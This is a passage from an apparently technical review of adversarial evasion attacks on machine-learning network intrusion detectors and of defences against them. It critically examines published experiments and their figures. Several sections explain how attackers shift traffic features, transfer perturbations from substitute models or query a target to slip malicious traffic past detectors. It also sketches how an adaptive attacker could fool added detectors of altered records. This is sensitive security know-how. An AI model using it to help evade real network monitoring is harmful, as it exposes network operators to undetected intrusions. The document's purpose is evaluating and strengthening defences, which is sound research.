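The models' day n losses differ in type as well as size. Judging from the scores, about half the test records were attacks. The support vector machine missed every attack and flagged about 70% of the benign records, so its accuracy was 0.150. The ordinary network missed about half the attacks and raised almost no false alarms. FGSM hid only 0.5% of the attacks from the convolutional network, and nearly all the accuracy that network lost came from false alarms. PGD lowered its accuracy to 0.584 but still hid only 8% of the attacks.

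After one routine retraining, every model was back above 0.92 on both measures. The ordinary network still missed 10% to 12% of attacks altered using the previous day's gradients, down from half before retraining. Under PGD, the share it missed rose to about 14% on the second day.

The support vector machine's recovery is too good to accept without a further check. For a linear detector with old weights w and new weights w′, an outdated FGSM step changes the logit of an attack record by

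−ε × (w′₁ · sign(w₁) + … + w′ₙ · sign(wₙ))

The three-feature detector from the section on FGSM had weights of −1, 2 and 3, and a budget of 0.1 lowered its logit by 0.6. If retraining moved the weights to −1.2, 1.8 and 3.1, the same changes to the features would lower the logit by 0.61, slightly more than before. The effect would vanish only if retraining reversed the sign of about half of the total weight, for example by turning the 3 into −3. Such a reversal would be surprising because the new training sample included the earlier days. However, the attack scenarios in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 change from day to day, which may have shifted the weights more than retraining on a stable network would. A mistake in applying the old changes to the later models would also produce exactly the clean scores. Publishing the weights for the three days would show which explanation is correct.

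The experiment gives little evidence of how well the retrained models resist attack. An attacker who obtained the new weights could presumably do the same damage again, and elShehaby and Matrawy describe retraining only as an additional hurdle. They don't state the perturbation budget, so the size of the perturbations that stopped working is unknown.

### A botnet that imitates ordinary traffic

Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) used the substitute-model approach in *Adv-Bot*. In their scenario, malware has made a computer inside a company network part of a botnet, a group of infected machines controlled by one operator. The operator can observe that computer's traffic but knows nothing about the company's detector and gets no feedback from it.

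*Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha's thesis, describes an attack that needs no gradients. It shifts the features the attacker controls directly (duration, packet counts and byte counts) towards values typical of benign traffic, recalculates those that depend on them (such as bytes per packet), and leaves alone those that must not change (such as addresses and connection state). The attacker and defender each trained a perceptron, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours model, with different settings, on botnet records from CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

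Debatty (2023), a co-author, concludes that fooling such detectors under these constraints is "entirely possible". This contradicts the stronger claim that only an insider could evade a learned detector. It doesn't show that an outside attacker could cause the same losses as FGSM and PGD, because this attack works differently and a botnet suits the attacker unusually well. A botnet's operator controls both ends of the connection and can adjust the bytes sent in either direction. An intruder attacking someone else's server, as in most of NSL-KDD, controls only one end.

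elShehaby and Matrawy criticise the attack for assuming access to 50% of the target's training data. According to the thesis, the two sides received separate halves of each dataset, so the attacker had none of the defender's records, but did have more than 32,000 others from the same source. The objection still has force in that form. A real operator would see the traffic of one infected machine, and it might look quite different from that of the whole company.

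The experiment also doesn't use live traffic. The published algorithm changes values in a flow record and recalculates the ones that depend on them, although the thesis describes the method as acting on traffic. The recalculation keeps the rates consistent with the counts, but it doesn't test whether packets sent on a real network would arrive with the intended timing and sizes.

### When altered traffic becomes packets again

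Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, did convert the adversarial examples back into packets, and most of the attack's effect disappeared. They built on PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues that turns a sequence of packets into a black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one column per bit. The target, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic, raises an alert when it reproduces an image badly. PANDA applies FGSM only to the columns that encode the time between packets, so addresses, ports and packet lengths stay the same. On UQ-IoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, the altered images evade the autoencoder, and Bunzel and Siwakoti report that these images also evade other detectors.

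When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back in, the autoencoder's error returned almost to its original level. Saving the file undid part of the change because packet files store times in whole microseconds and each timestamp has to come after the one before. Their perturbation budget of 0.5 probably contributed too, because it lets FGSM change a bit from 0 or 1 to 0.5, which a packet can't store.

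They focus mainly on defence and propose two additional detectors for altered traffic. The first works on the images in memory, looking for reconstruction errors concentrated in the timing columns, and has an F1 of 0.999. The second examines timing in the saved packet files and has an F1 of 0.993. Both detectors focus on timing data because that is what PANDA changes, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about either detector. The second result is also less useful than it looks, because the saved traffic had already largely stopped fooling the original detector.

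This is one attack on one kind of detector, and a method that accounted for the rounding from the start might lose less in the conversion. But the comparison keeps the traffic and the autoencoder the same and changes only the conversion into packets, so it isolates the step that record-based tests leave out.

### Substitute models and queries on CICIDS2017

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, compared two kinds of outsider on CICIDS2017. One trains a substitute perceptron on data from the same distribution and transfers FGSM or PGD records from it. The other queries the target, using HopSkipJump or ZOO. Despite the title, the attacks edit features, followed by a repair step that restores permitted ranges and some relations between features. Accuracy at a budget of 0.03 was as follows:

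| Target | Clean | FGSM transfer | PGD transfer | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Perceptron | 98.2% | 71.0% | 35.0% | 92.1% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 72.5% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

The first three columns use 20,000 records and the last uses 1,000, on which clean accuracy was slightly lower. The forest lost about 5 points under ZOO, and logistic regression lost none.

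The perceptron's fall to 35% shows that an attacker can do severe damage without the target's weights, at least when the substitute is the same kind of model and was trained on the same kind of data. HopSkipJump did much less damage to the perceptron. On NSL-KDD, however, it succeeded on most records with changes of up to 0.2, so the low budget and ten iterations in this test probably explain much of the difference.

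Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi single out the forest as consistently stable because its accuracy was exactly 80.49% under both FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. But about 80% of the flows in CICIDS2017 are benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would score almost the same. The forest may therefore have missed nearly every altered attack, as the forest on ACI-IoT-2023 apparently did. The convolutional network's accuracy under PGD is also close to 80% at every budget. Recall under attack would show whether the detectors missed the attacks, but the comparison reports only accuracy and success rates.

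A second test applied the transferred attacks to CICIDS2018 traffic, with the detectors still trained on CICIDS2017. The forest's accuracy went from 72.045% to 72.040% under PGD, a difference of one record in 20,000, and the perceptron's fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that altered records transfer poorly between datasets. But 72.6% of that traffic was benign, so even before the attack both detectors were less accurate than one that never raises an alert. They detected almost none of the malicious traffic, which left few detections for the attacks to prevent.

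### What real attackers do

Intruders who could use gradients may not bother to. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradient computations. They also examined a security company's working phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a smaller group that the team examined used tricks known for decades.

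Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. They argue from this that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that researchers should count human effort as well as queries.

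None of these cases involves network traffic, and each could miss a successful gradient attack. An intruder who evades detection triggers no alert to report. The 9,000 pages were those near the detector's decision boundary, so they would not include a page that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

### Which assumptions drive the difference

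Attackers don't seem to need a detector's exact weights to cause large losses. Attacks built on a substitute trained on similar data took the CICIDS2017 perceptron from 98% to 35%. Attacks built on day-old weights were much less effective in the retraining experiment, which is odd, since those weights should resemble the current ones at least as closely as an independent substitute's do. The two experiments used different datasets, budgets and models, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they make it risky to rely on retraining for protection.

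Access to representative data matters more, because an attacker needs it to build a good substitute model. In both Adv-Bot and the CICIDS2017 test, the attacker's data came from the same source as the defender's. No experiment here shows how fast the losses shrink as the attacker's data become less similar to the defender's, since the detectors in the CICIDS2018 test had already failed before the attack.

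For NSL-KDD, the decisive assumption is probably that the attacker can edit records freely. It is the only assumption that an attacker cannot make up for by knowing more about the detector. The fall to 8.85% accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who can write to the detector's input. To find the corresponding figure for an outsider, researchers would have to alter packets from the original DARPA traffic, extract the features again, and measure recall on the resulting malicious records.

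## Whether adversarial training restores detection

Adversarial training adds altered records, such as those of padded connections, to the training data with their correct labels so that the detector learns to recognise them. On NSL-KDD, it makes small changes less effective at evading detection, but large changes still work. Some of its best published results come from tests in which the attacker took no account of the defence.

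### A loop and a fixed batch

The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, in which an attacker raises the loss and training lowers it again, becomes a loop in practice:

1. Take a batch of training records.
2. Run PGD on them against the network's current weights.
3. Keep the true labels, so that a disguised neptune record still counts as an attack.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the original and altered records together.
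5. Go on to the next batch and run PGD again, this time against the new weights.

Another procedure needs less computation. It alters the training records once to attack an already trained detector, then retrains on the original and altered records together. Papers call both procedures adversarial training, but the two can produce very different detectors.

Suppose a normal record has a scaled connection count of 0.4 and a SYN error share of 0.2, while an attack record has 0.6 and 0.8. The budget is 0.15. Each detector below is a logistic regression that uses only one of the two features, so FGSM changes only that feature:

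| Training data | Reports an attack if | Attack record altered against the first detector | Attack record altered against this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | count > 0.5 | (0.45, 0.80), normal | (0.45, 0.80), normal |
| The same, plus one altered batch | SYN share > 0.7 | (0.45, 0.80), attack | (0.60, 0.65), normal |
| The same, plus a second altered batch | SYN share > 0.5 | (0.45, 0.80), attack | (0.60, 0.65), attack |

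The second and third detectors would both get a perfect score on the first batch of altered records, but the second fails as soon as the attacker recomputes the attack. The third withstands any change within the budget, because the attack record's SYN error share can't fall below 0.65 and the normal record's can't rise above 0.35.

Soon after Mądry's work, *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy, 2019) applied the min-max approach to intrusion detection on UNSW-NB15. It also found that principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations of them, can make a network more robust. *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020) extended the approach to NSL-KDD, with three types of network and five types of attack.

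### Stronger training records, more robust networks

In a 2021 experiment on adversarial training with NSL-KDD, Debicha and colleagues examined the budget used to alter training records and the share of altered records in the training data. They generated all the altered records with PGD and tried shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They describe generating the records before mixing them into the training data, which is consistent with using a fixed batch throughout. However, they trained with IBM's toolbox, which may have regenerated the records during training.

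After training each network, they attacked it with PGD at increasing budgets. This order implies that they recomputed the attack against the defended network, which makes the result more credible than a test on adversarial records generated before the training. They don't state the number of PGD steps, so it is unclear how thorough the attack was.

All the defended networks were more robust than the original, whose accuracy had fallen to 8.85%, but a large enough attack budget still lowered their accuracy considerably. The paper plots the defended networks' accuracies but doesn't list them. A larger training budget helped up to a point, by forcing the attacker to make bigger changes. A larger share of altered records helped only when the training budget was 0.7.

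Debicha and colleagues suggest that the share mattered so little because dropout limits overfitting. They also suggest that further altered records add little new information once the network has trained on enough of them, which seems more convincing. This second explanation would also fit the exception at a budget of 0.7, which allows a much wider range of changes that the network may need more examples to cover.

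Accuracy on unaltered records fell slightly, reportedly because the decision boundary shifted. Some loss is unavoidable at large budgets. If a normal record and an attack record differ by at most twice the budget in every feature, an attacker can turn both into the same record, and no detector can label it correctly in both cases. With a budget of 0.7 on standardised features, this applies to any pair within 1.4 standard deviations in every feature. For the number of bytes sent, that is about 5.5 million bytes, using the earlier estimate of the standard deviation. A network trained this way can hardly use byte counts to separate ordinary connections, and byte counts are among the features an intruder can change most easily.

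### Detecting that someone altered the record

In 2022 Debicha and colleagues tried a different defence, which leaves the intrusion detector unchanged and adds networks that label each record "clean" or "altered". Each added network starts from a copy of some of the detector's layers, so it doesn't have to learn the structure of the traffic from scratch.

The best version divided the NSL-KDD features into groups of correlated features, gave each group its own subnetwork and altered-record detector, and combined the outputs with the Dempster-Shafer rule, which takes account of how certain each one is. Half of each test set was unaltered, so random guessing would score about 50%. The columns show the attack used in the test:

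| Attack used in training | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.91% | 95.38% | 50.99% | 86.83% |
| PGD | 93.52% | 99.13% | 51.07% | 79.23% |
| C&W | 61.36% | 54.28% | 93.12% | 80.00% |
| DeepFool | 80.81% | 72.30% | 52.69% | 100.00% |
| All four | 98.18% | 99.79% | 88.93% | 99.73% |

Training on FGSM also protects well against PGD, which is unsurprising because PGD repeats the same kind of step. It doesn't protect against C&W, one of the best-known attacks, so a defender who tested only against PGD would wrongly conclude that the defence works on unfamiliar attacks in general.

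The paper calls these figures detection rates, but they appear to be accuracies, because detectors that flag almost nothing score 50% instead of zero. A detector with 99.13% accuracy on a balanced test set could therefore raise false alarms on up to 1.74% of the clean records, or 17,400 per million clean flows.

Debicha and colleagues computed the attacks against the intrusion detector alone, so they didn't test an attacker who also knows about the additional networks and tries to deceive them as well as the detector. That attacker could run PGD on the sum of two losses, one for the intrusion label and one for the label "altered". The high scores against FGSM may also be partly due to invalid values, such as fractional counts, which a network could learn to spot without learning anything about well-made evasions.

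For comparison, they trained a second intrusion detector on equal amounts of clean and altered data and flagged any record on which it disagreed with the original. This approach averaged 71.69% across all the tests, against 81.85% for their own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training, because when both detectors recognise an altered attack as an attack, the test counts a miss even though the alteration failed to hide the attack.

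*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combines the two ideas by training classifiers to label traffic as normal, an ordinary attack or an altered attack. The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25. The paper reports this as a 44.46% reduction, but that is roughly the share that remained, and the actual reduction is about 55%. It also found that the benefit depends on the type of attack and on the altered records used in training.

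### Regularising each layer

Nasir and colleagues present LARAR, one of the two 2026 defences, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*. LARAR extends the defence from Heydari and Nyarko's 2025 paper, which has the same main title. Both papers report results on UNSW-NB15, not NSL-KDD.

LARAR trains in a loop, with a budget that grows from 0 to 0.3 over 20 passes through the data. For each hidden layer, it measures how much the layer's output changes when PGD alters the record, relative to the size of the original output. This vulnerability score then enters the loss, multiplied by a weight that the network learns. The accuracies at a budget of 0.3 were:

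| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Heydari and Nyarko's method | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

The threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights, so Nasir and colleagues presumably recomputed FGSM and PGD against each defended network. The transfer attack did less damage than either, which is reassuring because a more damaging transfer attack might have meant that the defence had only obscured the network's gradients. Attacks tailored to the defence remain future work.

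Even so, 31.45% is poor, because a detector that always gave the more common label would score at least 50% under any attack. The PGD attack was also weak, taking only ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, which is probably why single-step FGSM did more damage to both defended networks.

The learned weights are also a problem. The vulnerability scores are never negative, so the easiest way for training to lower this part of the loss is to keep reducing the weights, which fell from 1 to about −19. When a weight is negative, the loss falls as the layer reacts more strongly to altered records, which is the opposite of the term's purpose. At a learning rate of 0.001 and about 1,030 batches per pass, the weights probably became negative around the end of the first pass. Nasir and colleagues credit this term with the largest single gain in robustness, but it is hard to see how the formula as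 printed could produce it.

The earlier version of the defence, in Heydari and Nyarko's *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, looks far stronger. Under PGD at a budget of 0.15, its accuracy was 83.70%, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary network. The defence includes two additional loss terms that smooth the network's response to altered records, but accuracy was still 82.25% without them, so training on altered records apparently produced nearly all of the improvement. However, PGD's steps could not use a budget above 0.10, so its results at 0.10 and 0.15 are identical. FGSM used the full 0.15 and lowered accuracy further, to 80.49%.

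### An ensemble that catches every FGSM record

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the other 2026 defence, applies two layers of detection to NSL-KDD. Seven classifiers, most of them not neural networks, pass their predictions to a logistic regression, which makes the first decision. Any record it classifies as benign goes to an autoencoder, which checks it again by reconstruction error.

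The paper tests this ensemble with FGSM and with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two networks are trained against each other: one alters attack records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from benign traffic. Both attacks change only features the paper treats as modifiable. The ensemble detected 100% of the FGSM records and 87.55% of the GAN records.

FGSM used the gradients of a separate perceptron, and the GAN trained against its own discriminator and three simple classifiers. Neither attack was recomputed against the ensemble, whose training data already included records from both methods. The paper does not give a perturbation budget for FGSM. The 100% result therefore applies to records transferred from attacks on other models, made with methods already represented in the ensemble's training data, and of unknown strength.

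FGSM also did little harm to the undefended models, which leaves the defence little to restore:

| Model on NSL-KDD | F1, unaltered | F1 under FGSM | F1 under GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 77.05% | 83.58% | 76.30% |
| Gradient boosting | 80.05% | 84.27% | 73.22% |
| Perceptron | 78.90% | 78.78% | 71.48% |
| Logistic regression | 76.67% | 70.40% | 59.01% |
| Defended ensemble | 84.23% | 89.22% | 77.24% |

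If F1 rises under attack, either the attack made some records easier to classify or the test set contained a different mix of records. The same happens on UNSW-NB15, where the paper reports a 9.03% decay for the decision tree but its table shows F1 rising from 57.69% to 65.18%.

The perfect detection rate seems to come with many false alarms. The ensemble's average recall under FGSM was 89.47%. If it caught every attack and the average weights the two classes equally, it flagged about 21% of normal records (2 × 10.53%). Part of this comes from the autoencoder's threshold, which is set at the 95th percentile of the errors on validation data.

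### Testing a defence properly

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tested them with attacks designed for those defences. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that an attack always needs tuning by hand to the specific defence. The paper did not study network traffic, but its results are a good reason to distrust a defence tested only against a standard attack, and even more so one tested only on old records.

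To evade the two-layer ensemble, a tuned attack would have to get past the classifiers while keeping the autoencoder's error below its threshold. Some of the classifiers are trees, which have no gradients to follow, so the attacker would have to query the complete ensemble or train a substitute on its final outputs. Ordinary retraining undid much of the effect of an outdated attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but it also needs to be tested against an attack that uses the retrained model's gradients.

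The test should cover several budgets, including some larger than the training budget and one so large that high accuracy could only mean the attack is weak. PGD's steps should add up to at least twice the budget, and the researcher should add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. If FGSM still does more damage than PGD, as it did to both defended networks on UNSW-NB15, PGD needs better settings.

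The altered records should also be valid in training as well as in testing. A network trained on fractional protocol values learns to resist records that no intruder can send, and may learn nothing about a real switch from one service to another. A better training loop would apply the protocol rules after each PGD step and recompute the rates from the counts before adding the records to the batch.

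Finally, the defended and undefended detectors should have the same false-alarm rate. The researcher sets each detector's alert threshold on unaltered normal records so that, for example, 1% of them raise an alert, and then measures recall on altered attacks without changing the threshold. KDDTest+ has enough normal records for a rough estimate at 1%, but not at the much lower rates needed on a real network.

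A detector can look robust just by raising more alerts. Heydari and Nyarko's defended network kept a recall of 95% under PGD at a budget of 0.15. On clean data, however, it had an accuracy of 86.04%, a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.83. Together, these figures imply that about 63% of the test records were attacks and that the network flagged roughly a third of the normal ones. The random forest in the same study flagged about 6%. On a network with a million mostly normal flows, the defended detector would raise more than 300,000 false alarms even without any evasion attacks.
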